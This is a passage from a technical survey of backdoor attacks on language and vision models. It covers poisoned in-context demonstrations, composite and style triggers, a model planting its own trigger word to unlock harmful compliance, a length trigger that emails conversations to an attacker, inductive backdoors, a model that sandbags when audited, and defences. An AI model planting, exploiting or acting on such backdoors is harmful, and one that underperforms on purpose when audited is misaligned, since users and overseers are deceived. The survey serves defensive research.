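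Partial control also makes the attack harder. Suppose an attacker has written 50 of the 1,000 examples in a shared library, and an application picks ten at random for each prompt. About 40% of prompts would contain at least one poisoned example. Only about 1 in 19,000 would contain five or more, and in Zhao and colleagues' tests on film reviews, the attack needed five for its success rate to stay above 90%. Many applications instead choose examples that resemble the query, which would let the attacker concentrate the poisoned examples on one topic. Both cases need new measurements, because a success rate published for a fully poisoned context may not apply to them.

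The other reason to use a backdoor is that owners test what they receive. In BadChain, Xiang and colleagues give the example of a customer who hires an outside service to write prompts. If the service delivered a prompt that always produced wrong answers, the customer would reject it after a few trials. A prompt that produces wrong answers only when a trigger appears could pass those trials. They assume the attacker has no access to the weights or training data but can alter the user's prompt, either as the hired service or by intercepting messages.

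The owner's tests sometimes reveal a hidden rule. With the format variant of ICLAttack, OPT-13B's clean accuracy on film reviews fell only from 92.0% to 90.2%, but GPT-Neo 2.7B's clean accuracy on news topics fell by almost eight points. An owner who knew the original prompt's accuracy would have noticed the second drop.

### How clean and poisoned demonstrations compete

A contributor to a shared library also has to compete with the honest examples in the prompt. Ren and colleagues analyse this as a contest between two ideas that the model might take from its demonstrations, the real task and the backdoor. Let $r$ be the weight the demonstrations give to the task divided by the weight they give to the backdoor. Under their assumptions, the probability that the attack succeeds on a triggered input is at most

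$$\frac{1}{1+r}, \qquad r \;\propto\; \frac{P(\text{task})}{P(\text{backdoor})} \cdot u^{m} \cdot v^{n}$$

The fraction on the right is the model's preference before it reads any demonstrations. There are $m$ poisoned demonstrations and $n$ clean ones. The factor $u$ compares how probable a poisoned demonstration's label is under the task and under the backdoor, and $v$ does the same for a clean one.

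Suppose the model's initial odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the task. Each poisoned example is ten times as likely under the backdoor as under the task ($u = 0.1$), and each clean example is twice as likely under the task as under the backdoor ($v = 2$). With four examples of each kind and the constant of proportionality set to 1, $r = 100 \times 0.0001 \times 16 = 0.16$, so the attack could succeed up to 86% of the time. Adding six clean examples raises $r$ to 10.24 and lowers the limit to about 9%.

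The derivation requires the weights of the two ideas to vary independently, which is doubtful because if the model has only these two ideas, one must lose weight whenever the other gains it. The formula also fits wrongly labelled demonstrations better than ICLAttack's correct ones. When a triggered negative review has the label "negative", the task predicts that label about as well as the backdoor does, so $u$ is close to 1. With $u = 0.9$ in the example above, the limit with four examples of each kind is only about 0.1%, so ICLAttack's high success on older models needs another explanation. The formula fits the later results, in which GPT-4 followed wrongly labelled demonstrations and GPT-4o mostly ignored correctly labelled ones, although those experiments differed in other ways too.

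The defence follows from the formula. Without needing to know the trigger, the owner adds clean demonstrations to the suspect prompt. The owner chooses half of them because they resemble the existing demonstrations and half because the model labels them correctly with high confidence. This defence reduced attack success by an average of 29.14 percentage points, compared with 3.47 and 3.06 points for two older defences that try to remove the trigger from the input.

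Results varied widely around the average. On film reviews, the ASR for GPT-Neo 1.3B fell from 92% to 36%. For OPT-66B it fell only from 100% to 76%, and clean accuracy dropped from 88% to 69%. Under the BadChain attack on mathematics problems, the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that contained the attacker's step fell only from 98% to 64%. The rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were already very low, as the table above shows, so the reported improvement on those models is small in absolute terms.

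Most of the benefit may come from the number of clean examples rather than how the owner selects them. On GPT-Neo 1.3B, randomly chosen examples gave an attack success rate only about nine points higher than the full method. Clarke and colleagues found the opposite effect in fine-tuning, where clean examples could make a backdoor stronger. An owner who adds clean data to counter a suspected backdoor therefore needs to know whether the backdoor would come from the training data or the context.

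### People who can only send input

The most common attacker position is being able to send a model text, which anyone with an account can do. It is also the weakest, because the sender cannot change the weights, the system prompt or what other users see. Senders can write a conditional rule into their own conversations, but it cannot deceive anyone else.

The risk grows when an attacker's text reaches someone else's context. *SkillPoison* (2026) considers agents that turn records of successful past work into reusable skills. An attacker who starts with the ability to send input and gets a few such records into the collection can then write demonstrations, which can influence what the agent does later, perhaps for other people.

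A sender can also activate an existing backdoor. In the prompt-injection attack by Chen, Li and colleagues, the attacker first contributes training data and later places text containing the trigger where the model will read it. A threat model that listed only one of these kinds of access would omit part of the attack.

The table shows the access each position provides by itself. Apart from the company that runs the model and the builder of the deployment, these attackers can send input only as ordinary users or by publishing text that the model may read.

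| Position | Weights | Training data | Chat template | System prompt and demonstrations | Plausible attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of weights | Full control until release | Full control until release | Can supply one | None | Small publisher, insider |
| Company that runs the model | Full control at all times | Full control | Full control | Its own system message | Insider, intruder |
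| Data contributor | Indirect, through training | A small share | None | None | Outside data firm, crowd worker |
| Labeller or writer of completions | Indirect, through training | Labels or answers only | None | None | Crowd worker |
| Distributor of model files | Could alter them, but need not | None | Full control until download | Can add text through the template | Anyone who republishes models |
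| Builder of the deployment | None needed | None needed | Full control | Full control | Contractor, insider |
| Contributor to shared examples | None | None | None | Some demonstrations | Member of the public |
| Sender of input | None | None | None | None, unless the system stores and reuses the text | Anyone with an account |

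## Where the trigger sits and who puts it there

In the classical threat model, the trigger is in the test input, and the attacker usually puts it there. The sticker on the stop sign fits both assumptions, but one can hold without the other. If the trigger is a company's name, it is in the test input, but an unsuspecting customer may type it. If an attacker instead puts the trigger in the system prompt, the user's query contains nothing unusual. A threat model for a prompted model has to specify which segment of the prompt holds the trigger and who writes that segment.

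### Triggers outside the query

In ProAttack, the wording of the prompt is the trigger. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, put a question such as "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?" in front of each training text, using one wording for some texts of the target class and another for all other texts. They left the texts themselves unchanged, and every label was correct. The model learned to link the first wording with the target class, so at test time that wording produced the target label for texts of any class.

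The attack success rate (ASR) for BERT, a 2018 language model, was between 99.0% and 100% on three datasets, and clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's. With only 16 to 24 training examples per class, six poisoned examples gave GPT-Neo 1.3B an ASR above 95% on four of five datasets and 64% on the fifth. Both models are small and old, and each had a single task.

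Zhao and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that ProAttack evades two defences. ONION, which removes words that make a sentence much less predictable, left the ASR between 55% and 99.6%. The other defence, which rewrites the input into a fixed sentence structure, cut the ASR to between 21% and 41% on film reviews and news, but also lowered clean accuracy by 14 to 16 points. It made almost no difference on offensive-language detection.

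The developer normally writes the prompt, so an attacker who uses its wording as the trigger needs some control over when that wording appears, as in the format variant of ICLAttack. A defender who inspects only the reviews being classified will find nothing, because the trigger is in the instruction or template around them. The defender can test for it by running the same reviews under a reworded template and counting how many labels change.

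An attacker can also split the trigger between segments. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes backdoors that need one ordinary word (a "key") in the instruction and another in the input. The attacker trains the model and publishes it. In one task, the model labelled the emotion of a message, and the attacker's target label was "joy".

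Models tended to react to one key alone, so Huang and colleagues also trained them on messages with an incomplete trigger and the correct label. To check whether this worked, they measured the false triggered rate, which is the share of messages with missing or misplaced keys that the model wrongly labels "joy".

With 3% of the training data poisoned, LLaMA 7B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, and incomplete triggers produced the target label, "joyful", at most 2.06% of the time. An unpoisoned model labeled between 2.2% and 3.0% of the same messages joyful, so the incomplete triggers had no visible effect. With 1% poisoned, the attack was much less precise, as the ASR was only 28.1% and the key in the input produced the target label on its own 16.7% of the time. LLaMA 30B needed 10% of the data poisoned before both rates were good and stable.

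The model did not at first learn which segment each key belonged in, and the backdoor also activated when both keys were in the same segment, although the training data contained no such case. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues had to add correctly labelled examples with the keys in the wrong places. This matters for the threat model because an attacker may intend a backdoor to need a word in the developer's instruction, but any user who types both words can activate it.

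A defender has to inspect the instruction and the input together, because neither key does anything alone. Testing 10,000 candidate words one at a time therefore finds nothing, and testing every pairing of a word in the instruction with a word in the input takes 100 million trials. Huang and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, using the name of a voice assistant as the instruction key. The backdoor would then work only inside that product, and an honest developer would supply half the trigger by including the assistant's name in the instruction.

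### A trigger in the model's own answer

The trigger can also sit in the model's own earlier answers, since these are part of the conversation's context. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "dormant" as the trigger, which fits naturally into answers about volcanoes or bank accounts. The attacker poisons the fine-tuning data so that the model complies with a harmful request if its previous answer contains the word, and refuses otherwise. At test time, the attacker asks a harmless question that is likely to draw out the word, then makes the harmful request, without including the trigger in either message.

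Write $s$ for the system prompt, $H$ for the conversation so far, $u$ for the current query and $t$ for the trigger. A conventional attack adds the trigger to the query and aims for

$$P_\theta(a_{target} \mid s, H, u \oplus t) \approx 1$$

where $a_{target}$ is the answer the attacker wants. The answer-side attack leaves the query alone and aims for

$$P_\theta(a_{target} \mid s, H^*, u_{harm}) \approx 1$$

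where $H^*$ is a history in which one of the model's answers contains $t$, and $u_{harm}$ is a harmful request without it.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 1,000 conversations each. For the tests below, 5% of those conversations were poisoned. Each poisoned conversation had a counterpart that asked the same questions without the trigger word and contained a refusal. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 100 conversations per model, and the table gives counts on that basis.

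| Model | First answers with the word | Complied after the word | Complied without the word | Complied after an unrelated first question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 of 100 | 60 of 64 | 4 of 36 | 2 of 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 49 of 100 | 49 of 49 | 2 of 51 | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma 7B | 25 of 100 | 25 of 25 | 13 of 75 | 1 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 of 100 | 31 of 37 | 0 of 63 | 0 of 100 |

The reported ASR corresponds to the third column and excludes every conversation in which the word did not appear. Gemma's ASR of 100% is based on 25 conversations. Zhang and colleagues treat the ASR as the success rate of the whole attack because five hand-picked questions elicited the word in all 200 attempts on each model. That is a reasonable estimate for a careful attacker, but they did not test those five questions together with the harmful requests.

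The word may be only part of the trigger. Gemma complied in 13 of the 75 conversations where the first question did not elicit the word, compared with 1 of 100 after an unrelated question. The model may also be reacting to the subject of the first exchange.

A defender has to inspect the model's earlier turns as well as the user's messages. Three defences that clean or screen the input left the ASR between 71% and 100% at this poisoning rate, as expected when the input contains no trigger. Zhang and colleagues did not test a defence that inspects the model's answers. Their conversations had only two turns, so it is unclear whether the word would still work after a longer exchange.

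Some triggers are properties of the whole context rather than of any one segment. In *MetaBackdoor*, the trigger is the length of the context, to which every writer contributes. In one experiment, a model was trained to respond to a long enough conversation by emitting a command that would email the conversation to the attacker. It did so in 1 of 100 conversations below 500 tokens, 17 of 46 between 500 and 700, and 25 of 32 above 700. A defender cannot find such a trigger by reading the segments, but can test similar inputs at different lengths. One existing defence, which mixes random text into an input and checks whether the answer stays the same, detected a length backdoor only when the added text pushed the input past the threshold.

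### Style, topic and date

A trigger can be a writing style, which a defender cannot find by searching for a fixed word. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* tests six styles, including biblical, legal and informal writing. The backdoor adds a sentence of the attacker's choice to an otherwise ordinary answer. When the attacker planted the rule by fine-tuning, without knowing the test tasks, biblical style had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 97% on every model tested and a false positive rate of at most 2.5%. When the rule was in a hidden system prompt, the same style had an ASR of 90% on GPT-4.

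In the paper's threat model, an organisation uses the backdoored model to summarise emails and support tickets, and the attacker sends a ticket written partly in the chosen style. The defender has to inspect text from outsiders, and can compare the model's answer to a ticket with its answer to a plain paraphrase. The choice of style affects how often outsiders trigger the backdoor by accident. Few customers write in a biblical style, but many write informally, and a law firm regularly receives legal prose.

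A topic trigger is broader still. In the bias attack described earlier, the model slants its answers whenever someone asks about the chosen topic, in any words, so the attacker does not have to supply anything. A defender has to consider that the topic may come up in the user's query, a retrieved document or an earlier turn. Asking a suspect model and a reference model the same questions about many topics can reveal a slant, but only on the topics the tester included.

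Dates can enter the context through a system prompt, a tool or the news. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025), a benchmark for methods that find the inputs behind a given behaviour, includes a Llama 2 model that responds with a hostile phrase when given headlines from 2023. A tester who changes only the date in the system prompt might miss such a backdoor, because the headlines activate it.

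Another model in the benchmark deliberately gives wrong answers to science questions when a system log indicates that someone is auditing it. An honest auditor would supply this trigger. The model would look less capable in the audit than in use, whereas most backdoored models look normal in testing and misbehave later.

In the benchmark, the tester knows the bad behaviour and has to find the trigger. Graham and colleagues report that current methods struggle to find inputs that are both effective and naturally worded. A defender usually has a harder problem because they don't know the behaviour either.

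### Triggers that the training data never contained

All the weight backdoors above came from training data in which the trigger, or something close to it, appeared beside the attacker's behaviour. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) showed that a model can also acquire an inductive backdoor, in which it infers both the trigger and the behaviour from training data that contains neither.

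Their main example uses the *Terminator* films. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a machine built to do harm in the first film, which is set in 1984, and a machine with benevolent goals in the sequels. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on benevolent goals that match the later character. When they then told the model in the prompt that the year was 1984, it adopted malevolent goals. Neither the year 1984 nor the malevolent goals appeared in the fine-tuning data.

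This probably happened because the model already knew the films. Fine-tuning taught it to act as the character, and its earlier knowledge connected the character's goals to the year. The rule therefore depends on both the fine-tuning data and what the model learned before. An attacker would have to guess or test how a particular model generalises, which makes the method less dependable than writing the rule into the data.

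A second experiment used strings of digits as triggers. Each string contained a number in a fixed position, and the model had to act as the US president with that number, so "57201609" stood for the sixteenth, Abraham Lincoln. Betley and colleagues left some presidents out of the training data and tested whether the model could work out their triggers. It succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to 100% during the second pass through the data. The training loss showed no corresponding change, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed when the model learned the rule.

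Searching the data is more likely to help a defender in the presidents experiment than in the *Terminator* experiment. The presidents data contains many triggers of the same kind, so finding a few could reveal the pattern and suggest the missing ones. The *Terminator* data doesn't contain "1984" and its answers are all benevolent, so neither a search for the trigger nor a filter for harmful answers would find anything. Removing the most suspicious examples would not help either if no single example is suspicious.

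The data may still look odd as a whole, since a reader could recognise a film character in it. Betley and colleagues did not test defences or realistic ways of getting such data into a training set, so it is unclear whether existing filters would catch it. Testing the finished model is more direct. Trying every year from 1900 to 2030 takes only 131 versions of a prompt, but the tester must first suspect that the year matters.

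### Who supplies the trigger

*MetaBackdoor* criticises earlier work for leaving unclear who exploits a backdoor after it is planted. Its threat model distinguishes a colluding user, who works with the attacker or is the attacker, from an ordinary user, who activates the backdoor unknowingly. If the user colludes, the main victim is the model's owner; otherwise, the user is a victim too.

If a colluding user supplies the trigger, it can be narrow, because the user can write a query of exactly the right length. An attacker who relies on ordinary conversations needs a broad trigger, such as any length above a threshold, and a way to benefit without being present. A leaked conversation is useless to this attacker if it appears only on the victim's screen, so the email experiment depends on the application carrying out the model's command. *MetaBackdoor* therefore treats that experiment as a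 proof of concept.

A threat model needs two entries for documents, because an attacker may write one that contains the trigger or an honest author may include the trigger by chance. The model can also supply the trigger in its own answers, depending on what other people ask it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the first question was designed to make the model say "dormant", but an ordinary question about volcanoes could have the same effect.

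| Supplier | Example | What the attacker must do after planting the backdoor | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker as user | Query of an exact length | Get access to the application | Direct effect is confined to the attacker's own conversation |
| Attacker through a document | Support ticket in biblical style | Submit or publish the text | The application must read it |
| Unsuspecting user | Company name, long conversation | Nothing | The attacker cannot choose the time or victim |
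| Honest author of a document | News headlines from 2023 | Nothing | The application must retrieve the document |
| Developer | Prompt wording, name of a voice assistant | Nothing, if the developer happens to use the trigger | The attacker may have guessed wrongly |
| Model | "Dormant" in an earlier answer | Ask a leading question, or wait for someone else to ask one | The model may choose another word |

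A defence against one supplier of the trigger may not work against another. Blocking suspicious accounts could stop a colluding user from sending the trigger, but it does nothing when the trigger is a company name that appears in an honest review.

### How often honest queries contain the trigger

Suppose that a natural phrase occurs in 1 of 2,000 honest queries and always activates the backdoor. If $p$ is the frequency of the phrase and $n$ the number of independent queries, then

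$$\text{expected activations} = np, \qquad P(\text{no activation}) = (1-p)^n$$

In a test of 1,000 queries, the expected number of accidental activations is 0.5, and there is a 61% chance of seeing none. In a month of 600,000 queries, the expected number is 300, or about ten a day, so the model could easily pass the test and then misbehave every day in use.

| Frequency of the phrase | Expected in a 1,000-query test | Chance that the test has none | Expected in a month of 600,000 queries |
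|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.004% | 6,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 6 |
| 1 in 4 million | 0.00025 | 99.98% | 0.15 |

An attacker who relies on honest users to supply the trigger has to trade off reach and concealment. A phrase that occurs in 1 of 100 queries would affect 6,000 queries a month, but the test would almost certainly include it. At 1 in 100,000, the test would probably miss it, but the attack would affect only about six queries a month. An attacker who supplies the trigger doesn't face this trade-off and can choose the rarest condition available. Two keys that each occur independently in 1 of 2,000 queries would occur together in 1 of 4 million. Related words occur together more often, so the attacker would have to choose largely unrelated ones.

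The frequency in the example is realistic, but it depends heavily on who is talking to the model. Zhang and colleagues found the word "dormant" in about 1 of 1,760 exchanges in UltraChat, 1 of 5,000 in ChatAlpaca and 1 of 520 in WildChat, which consists of real conversations with ChatGPT. At those rates, between about 120 and 1,160 of 600,000 exchanges would contain the word. Most of these would do no visible harm in their attack, because the backdoor also needs a harmful request.

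A tester who wanted a 95% chance of including the 1-in-2,000 phrase at least once would need about 6,000 queries, and would still have to notice its effect. A phishing link would stand out, but one wrong label would be lost among the roughly 600 ordinary mistakes that a 90% accurate classifier makes on 6,000 queries.

Backdoors can also activate when the trigger is absent. If the false positive rate for biblical style were at its reported upper limit of 2.5%, 600,000 queries not written in that style would produce 15,000 unwanted insertions, and a test of 1,000 such queries would produce about 25. When a model learns a trigger this loosely, false positives could be more likely to expose the backdoor than natural occurrences of the trigger.

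The calculation assumes that the test queries resemble the queries the model receives in deployment. A test of short, separate questions will almost never activate a backdoor that needs a long conversation, however many questions it contains. A backdoor that activates on a future date has an expected zero activations in any test that uses today's date, and 600,000 in the first month after the trigger date arrives.

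## What the attacker wants the model to do

The film-review backdoor targets one class, "negative", which is enough when the trainer and the user share the same labels. Users of a prompted model choose their own label words, so the attacker has to target a meaning rather than a specific word.

Kandpal and colleagues' twelve unseen sentiment prompts only partly test whether a backdoor does this. In each prompt, the label for a bad film is an unfavourable word or a zero, so a model that had merely learned to prefer such labels after the trigger would also pass. The question "Should I avoid this film?" would distinguish that model from one with the intended backdoor, because the negative verdict is then "Yes".

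The attacker may not know what task the victim will give the model, and the output may be an essay, a picture or a program, for which no list of classes exists.

### A prompt made of four pictures

*Context is the Key* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2024) proposed a second threat model for in-context learning, this one for vision transformers. These models cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The attacked model has 371 million parameters and learned by filling in hidden parts of images. Its prompt is a grid of four pictures.

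| | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A rainy street | The same street without the rain |
| Query | Another rainy street | Blank, for the model to fill in |

The top row is a demonstration. If it showed a photograph beside a map of the photograph's objects, the model would draw such a map for the query picture instead of removing rain.

The attacker downloads a public model, with full knowledge of its weights and training data, retrains it for a few passes and publishes the result. Users may test it on their own trusted images. Once the model is in use, the attacker can alter only the query picture, because someone else supplies the example pair and the fourth picture is blank. The trigger is a green square in the top left corner. In the poisoned training samples, the square is on the query picture and the result is a plain green image. The example row stays clean so the model can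 still recognise the task.

Abad and colleagues describe two attackers. One wants a task-specific backdoor, which acts only when the trigger is present and the context sets a chosen task. The other wants a task-agnostic backdoor, which acts under any task, including tasks not in the training data.

### Degradation instead of success rate

Abad and colleagues give up the attack success rate (ASR) because a generated picture is not simply right or wrong. They measure how much worse the model does its task. Let $f$ be the honest model, $\hat{f}$ the backdoored one, $\phi$ a clean query picture, $\hat{\phi}$ the same picture with the trigger, and $\psi$ the usual score for the task. Leaving out the rest of the prompt, the degradation is

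$$\Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\psi(f(\phi))] - \mathbb{E}[\psi(\hat{f}(\hat{\phi}))]}{\mathbb{E}[\psi(f(\phi))]} \times 100$$

Semantic segmentation labels every pixel in a picture with a class such as road or sky. Its score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), measures how much the predicted regions overlap the correct ones, from 0 to 1. The clean model scores 0.49 and the backdoored one 0.05 on triggered pictures, a degradation of 89.8%. For metrics that measure error, degradation is the percentage increase, which can exceed 100%.

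They count an attack as successful if it causes degradation above 30%. They chose this threshold by laying a green tint of increasing strength over a standard set of small photographs and running an ordinary image classifier on the results. At 40% strength, the classifier's accuracy fell from 72.63% to about 50%, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look, fell by 30%. They argue that images this poor should not be used in a later system.

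That is a reasonable basis for judging green tints by SSIM, but they also apply the threshold to overlap scores and depth errors, where nothing ties 30% to a practical loss. For the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of image quality, the increase in error that a 30% fall represents depends on the starting score. Such a fall multiplies the squared error by 4.7 on dark photographs, where the honest model scores 22.26 decibels, and by 6.5 on rainy pictures, where it scores 27.01.

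Degradation also doesn't show whether the attacker got the green image. An average drop of 40% could mean that every image is somewhat spoiled, or that some are solid green and the rest are fine. Degradation is a suitable measure when the attacker would accept any bad result, but the attacker in these experiments wanted one particular image. The researchers could have counted the outputs that were almost entirely green, which would have given an attack success rate (ASR).

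### Does the backdoor keep to its task?

For each task-specific attack, Abad and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the training images for one task: 5,000 for segmentation, 3,250 for removing rain and 121 for brightening dark photographs. They stress the smallest number, which is 0.06% of the roughly 191,000 samples used to train the original model. Poisoning those 121 images reduced PSNR on dark photographs by 42.3%. Reducing segmentation performance by 89.8% took 5,000 poisoned images, or 2.6% of the total. The 0.06% and 2.6% figures make the attack look more efficient than it was, because they are shares of the original model's training data. In the attacker's own retraining data, one in four images for the target task was poisoned.

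The table compares each backdoored model's score on triggered pictures with the backdoor-free model's score on clean ones. The last task was not in the training data.

| Task in the context | Score | Segmentation poisoned | Dark photographs poisoned | Rain removal poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation | mIoU | −89.8% | 0% | −2.0% |
| Brightening dark photographs | PSNR | −32.8% | −42.3% | −18.3% |
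| Removing rain | PSNR | −24.0% | −19.6% | −55.9% |
| Removing noise | PSNR | −42.4% | −29.3% | −34.3% |
| Estimating depth | Error | +292.9% | +17.9% | +32.1% |
| Single-object segmentation | mIoU | −97.3% | +4.1% | +4.1% |

The segmentation column contradicts the paper's claim that a task-specific backdoor acts if and only if the trigger is present and the context sets the chosen task. That backdoor did more damage to single-object segmentation, where the score fell from 0.73 to 0.02, than to its own target task. The same model scored 0.61 without the trigger, so the trigger accounts for most of the fall. The green square does not harm segmentation in itself, since the other two backdoored models scored 0.76 on pictures that carried it.

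By the paper's 30% threshold, the segmentation backdoor succeeds on four of the five tasks it was not meant to affect, and the rain backdoor succeeds on two. Only the dark-photograph backdoor stays below the threshold on every task other than its target, and on noise removal it does so by less than one point. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the segmentation backdoor affects other tasks and attribute this to similarity between the tasks.

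The denoising results may overstate how far the backdoor spreads to other tasks. All three models lost about 30% to 40% on denoising, though none was trained on poisoned examples of that task. A model without a backdoor that removed the noise but left the green square in place would probably lose PSNR too, because the reference picture has no square. The formula compares triggered pictures with clean ones, so it cannot separate the backdoor's effect from the square's.

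Performance without the trigger also fell more than the text suggests. The text gives 4.96% as the largest loss, on rain removal, and describes the effect on other tasks as smaller or absent. But in the results, the segmentation backdoor lowered performance on single-object segmentation by 16.4%, and the rain backdoor raised one measure of depth error by 25%.

### Triggered inputs from other tasks

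Kandpal and colleagues write that a backdoor should influence the model only on triggered inputs from the target task, but their auxiliary-task criterion leaves out the trigger. A sentiment backdoor could therefore ruin every translation containing "Instance" and still meet it. Abad and colleagues noticed that the earlier paper had not measured this. Their own results supply the reason to make it a separate criterion:

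$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T_{aux}}\, S\big(F_{\hat{\theta}}(t(x);\, p, l, \mathbf{x}_c, \mathbf{y}_c),\, y\big) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T_{aux}}\, S\big(F_{\theta}(t(x);\, p, l, \mathbf{x}_c, \mathbf{y}_c),\, y\big) - \varepsilon$$

Here $t(x)$ is the auxiliary input with the trigger added, and $\varepsilon$ is a stated tolerance. On any task other than the target, the backdoored model should handle triggered inputs about as well as the original model does. Both models receive the trigger, so the comparison excludes any harm the trigger does by itself. For example, a German sentence that contains "Instance" may be awkward to translate, but the backdoored model need only translate it about as well as the original does.

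When the trigger is natural, an attacker has a practical reason to care whether the backdoor affects other tasks. If a company name flips film verdicts but also garbles translations, every user who translates a letter to that company may notice something wrong. If the trigger is a random token that nobody types by accident, the spread does the attacker little harm, though it can still help a defender who suspects a trigger but doesn't know the target task, since a test on a neighbouring task may expose the backdoor. The segmentation backdoor would fail the criterion under any sensible tolerance.

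The task-agnostic attacker wants the opposite, and for that attacker a low score on the left-hand side is the measure of success.

### Spreading the backdoor on purpose

Abad and colleagues tried to build task-agnostic backdoors by poisoning two tasks one after the other, using all six ordered pairs of tasks involving segmentation, dark photographs and rain. The trigger reduced the single-object segmentation score to zero in three of the six models and changed it by less than 5% in the other three. All three successes included segmentation, and a backdoor in segmentation alone had already worked on single-object segmentation, so they are weak evidence that combining tasks makes a backdoor general.

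Segmentation followed by rain removal wiped out single-object segmentation, while the reverse order left it intact. The paper suggests that an attacker should start with the more complex task. One of the successful models would be easy to detect because its clean scores fell by 24% on segmentation and 42% on rain removal. The paper's largest figure, "13×", comes from depth estimation, where one error measure rose from 0.08 to 1.17.

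In a further experiment, the attacker had no data from any task the model already performs. Abad and colleagues planted the backdoor through a new task, colouring black-and-white photographs. The trigger then cut PSNR by 35% to 46% when the model brightened dark photographs or removed rain or noise, but it hardly affected either kind of segmentation. Depth error rose by 71% even without the trigger, so a user who tested depth estimation would notice the change.

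### What the two defences achieved

A user who can only change the prompt might look for an example pair that weakens the backdoor. Abad and colleagues tried 485 pairs on the dark-photograph backdoor, and PSNR on triggered pictures ranged only from 7.2 to 7.5. Their main results list 12.84 for the same attack, and they do not explain the difference. They do not report trying an example that pairs the green square with a correct result, the closest match to the triggered demonstrations that weakened the 2023 language-model backdoors.

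The other defence was to fine-tune the model on clean data for five passes. With the complete dataset for the attacked task, the drop on segmentation shrank from 89.8% to 73.5%, and the drop on dark photographs shrank from 42.3% to 38.9%. The paper nevertheless counts the dark-photograph backdoor as removed. The rain backdoor still cut PSNR by 30.5%, though it cut SSIM by only 16.5%. When a user who did not know the attacked task fine-tuned the rain model on segmentation instead, the backdoor still cut PSNR by 50.9% and SSIM by 43.5%.

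The weak results do not prove that the backdoor resists fine-tuning in general. The dark-photograph dataset has 485 images, so the test with 1% of it used about five images. Abad and colleagues expect that long enough retraining would remove the backdoor.

### An instruction that nobody typed

For text, an attacker can describe the goal in ordinary language. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, define an attack by a trigger scenario $X_t$, which is a described set of requests such as "discussing Joe Biden", and a virtual prompt $p$, which is an instruction such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The backdoored model $M$ should behave as follows, where $\oplus$ joins two texts:

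$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The virtual prompt is never in the context, so a defender cannot find it by reading the input. A target class is a special case in which the scenario is "reviews containing a certain word" and the instruction is "call the film bad". When the target is defined by a scenario and an instruction, it no longer depends on the user's label words.

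The attacker contributes only instruction-tuning data. In the main experiments, 520 of the 52,000 training examples for Alpaca 7B, a small model from 2023, contained answers written as if the virtual prompt had been present. For each topic, the table gives the share of 200 answers that ChatGPT judged negative. The teacher is the larger model that wrote the poisoned answers.

| Topic | Honest Alpaca | Honest Alpaca, openly told to be negative | Backdoored Alpaca | Teacher, openly told to be negative |
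|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

The attack's 44.5% success rate matches the teacher's rate when it was given the instruction explicitly, though it would be mediocre for a classifier backdoor. Some requests leave no room for a slant, such as a question about which president Biden served under as vice president. The virtual prompt asked for a subtle effect "when appropriate", so an attack that succeeded 100% of the time would not have been subtle.

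An attack's success rate (ASR) should be compared with the honest model's rate as well as with the ceiling. When the attacker wanted praise for Biden instead, 93.0% of the backdoored model's answers were positive, but so were 82.5% of the honest model's. The same problem arises with jailbreak backdoors. In the tests by Li and colleagues, five backdoored versions of Mistral 7B complied with 88.9% of triggered harmful requests on average, while the original complied with 83.2%. The backdoors had still taught the models a rule, since without the trigger they complied with only 57.6% on average. They had mostly learned to refuse when the trigger was absent, which the ASR of 88.9% doesn't reveal on its own.

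Yan and colleagues also test how closely the attack keeps to its scenario, using contrast instructions, which ask for the same kind of work on a different subject and so remove the trigger. One attack, designed to insert a harmless line into Python programs, did so in 39.6% of them and in 3.0% of Java programs. A model could pass this test and fail the criterion for auxiliary tasks, or the reverse, because that criterion keeps the trigger and changes the task.

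The best defence was to have ChatGPT rate the training examples and to discard the poor ones. This returned the model to about its normal level for four of the seven attacks, but worked less well on abortion and on praise for Biden. Adding an instruction to avoid bias had almost no effect on the slanted answers. The effect of model size varied between studies. Yan and colleagues saw little difference between 7 and 13 billion parameters in negative steering, but when Li and colleagues ran the attack on Llama 2 chat models, it succeeded 13.8% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 81.7% at 13 billion.

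The attacker can target something other than the answer, such as how much the model reasons. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes backdoors that make a model skip its step-by-step reasoning and others that make it reason at excessive length. If a triggered model gives the right answer after ten times the usual amount of reasoning, an accuracy test won't detect the attack, but someone still has to pay for the extra computation.

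### Programs that misbehave later

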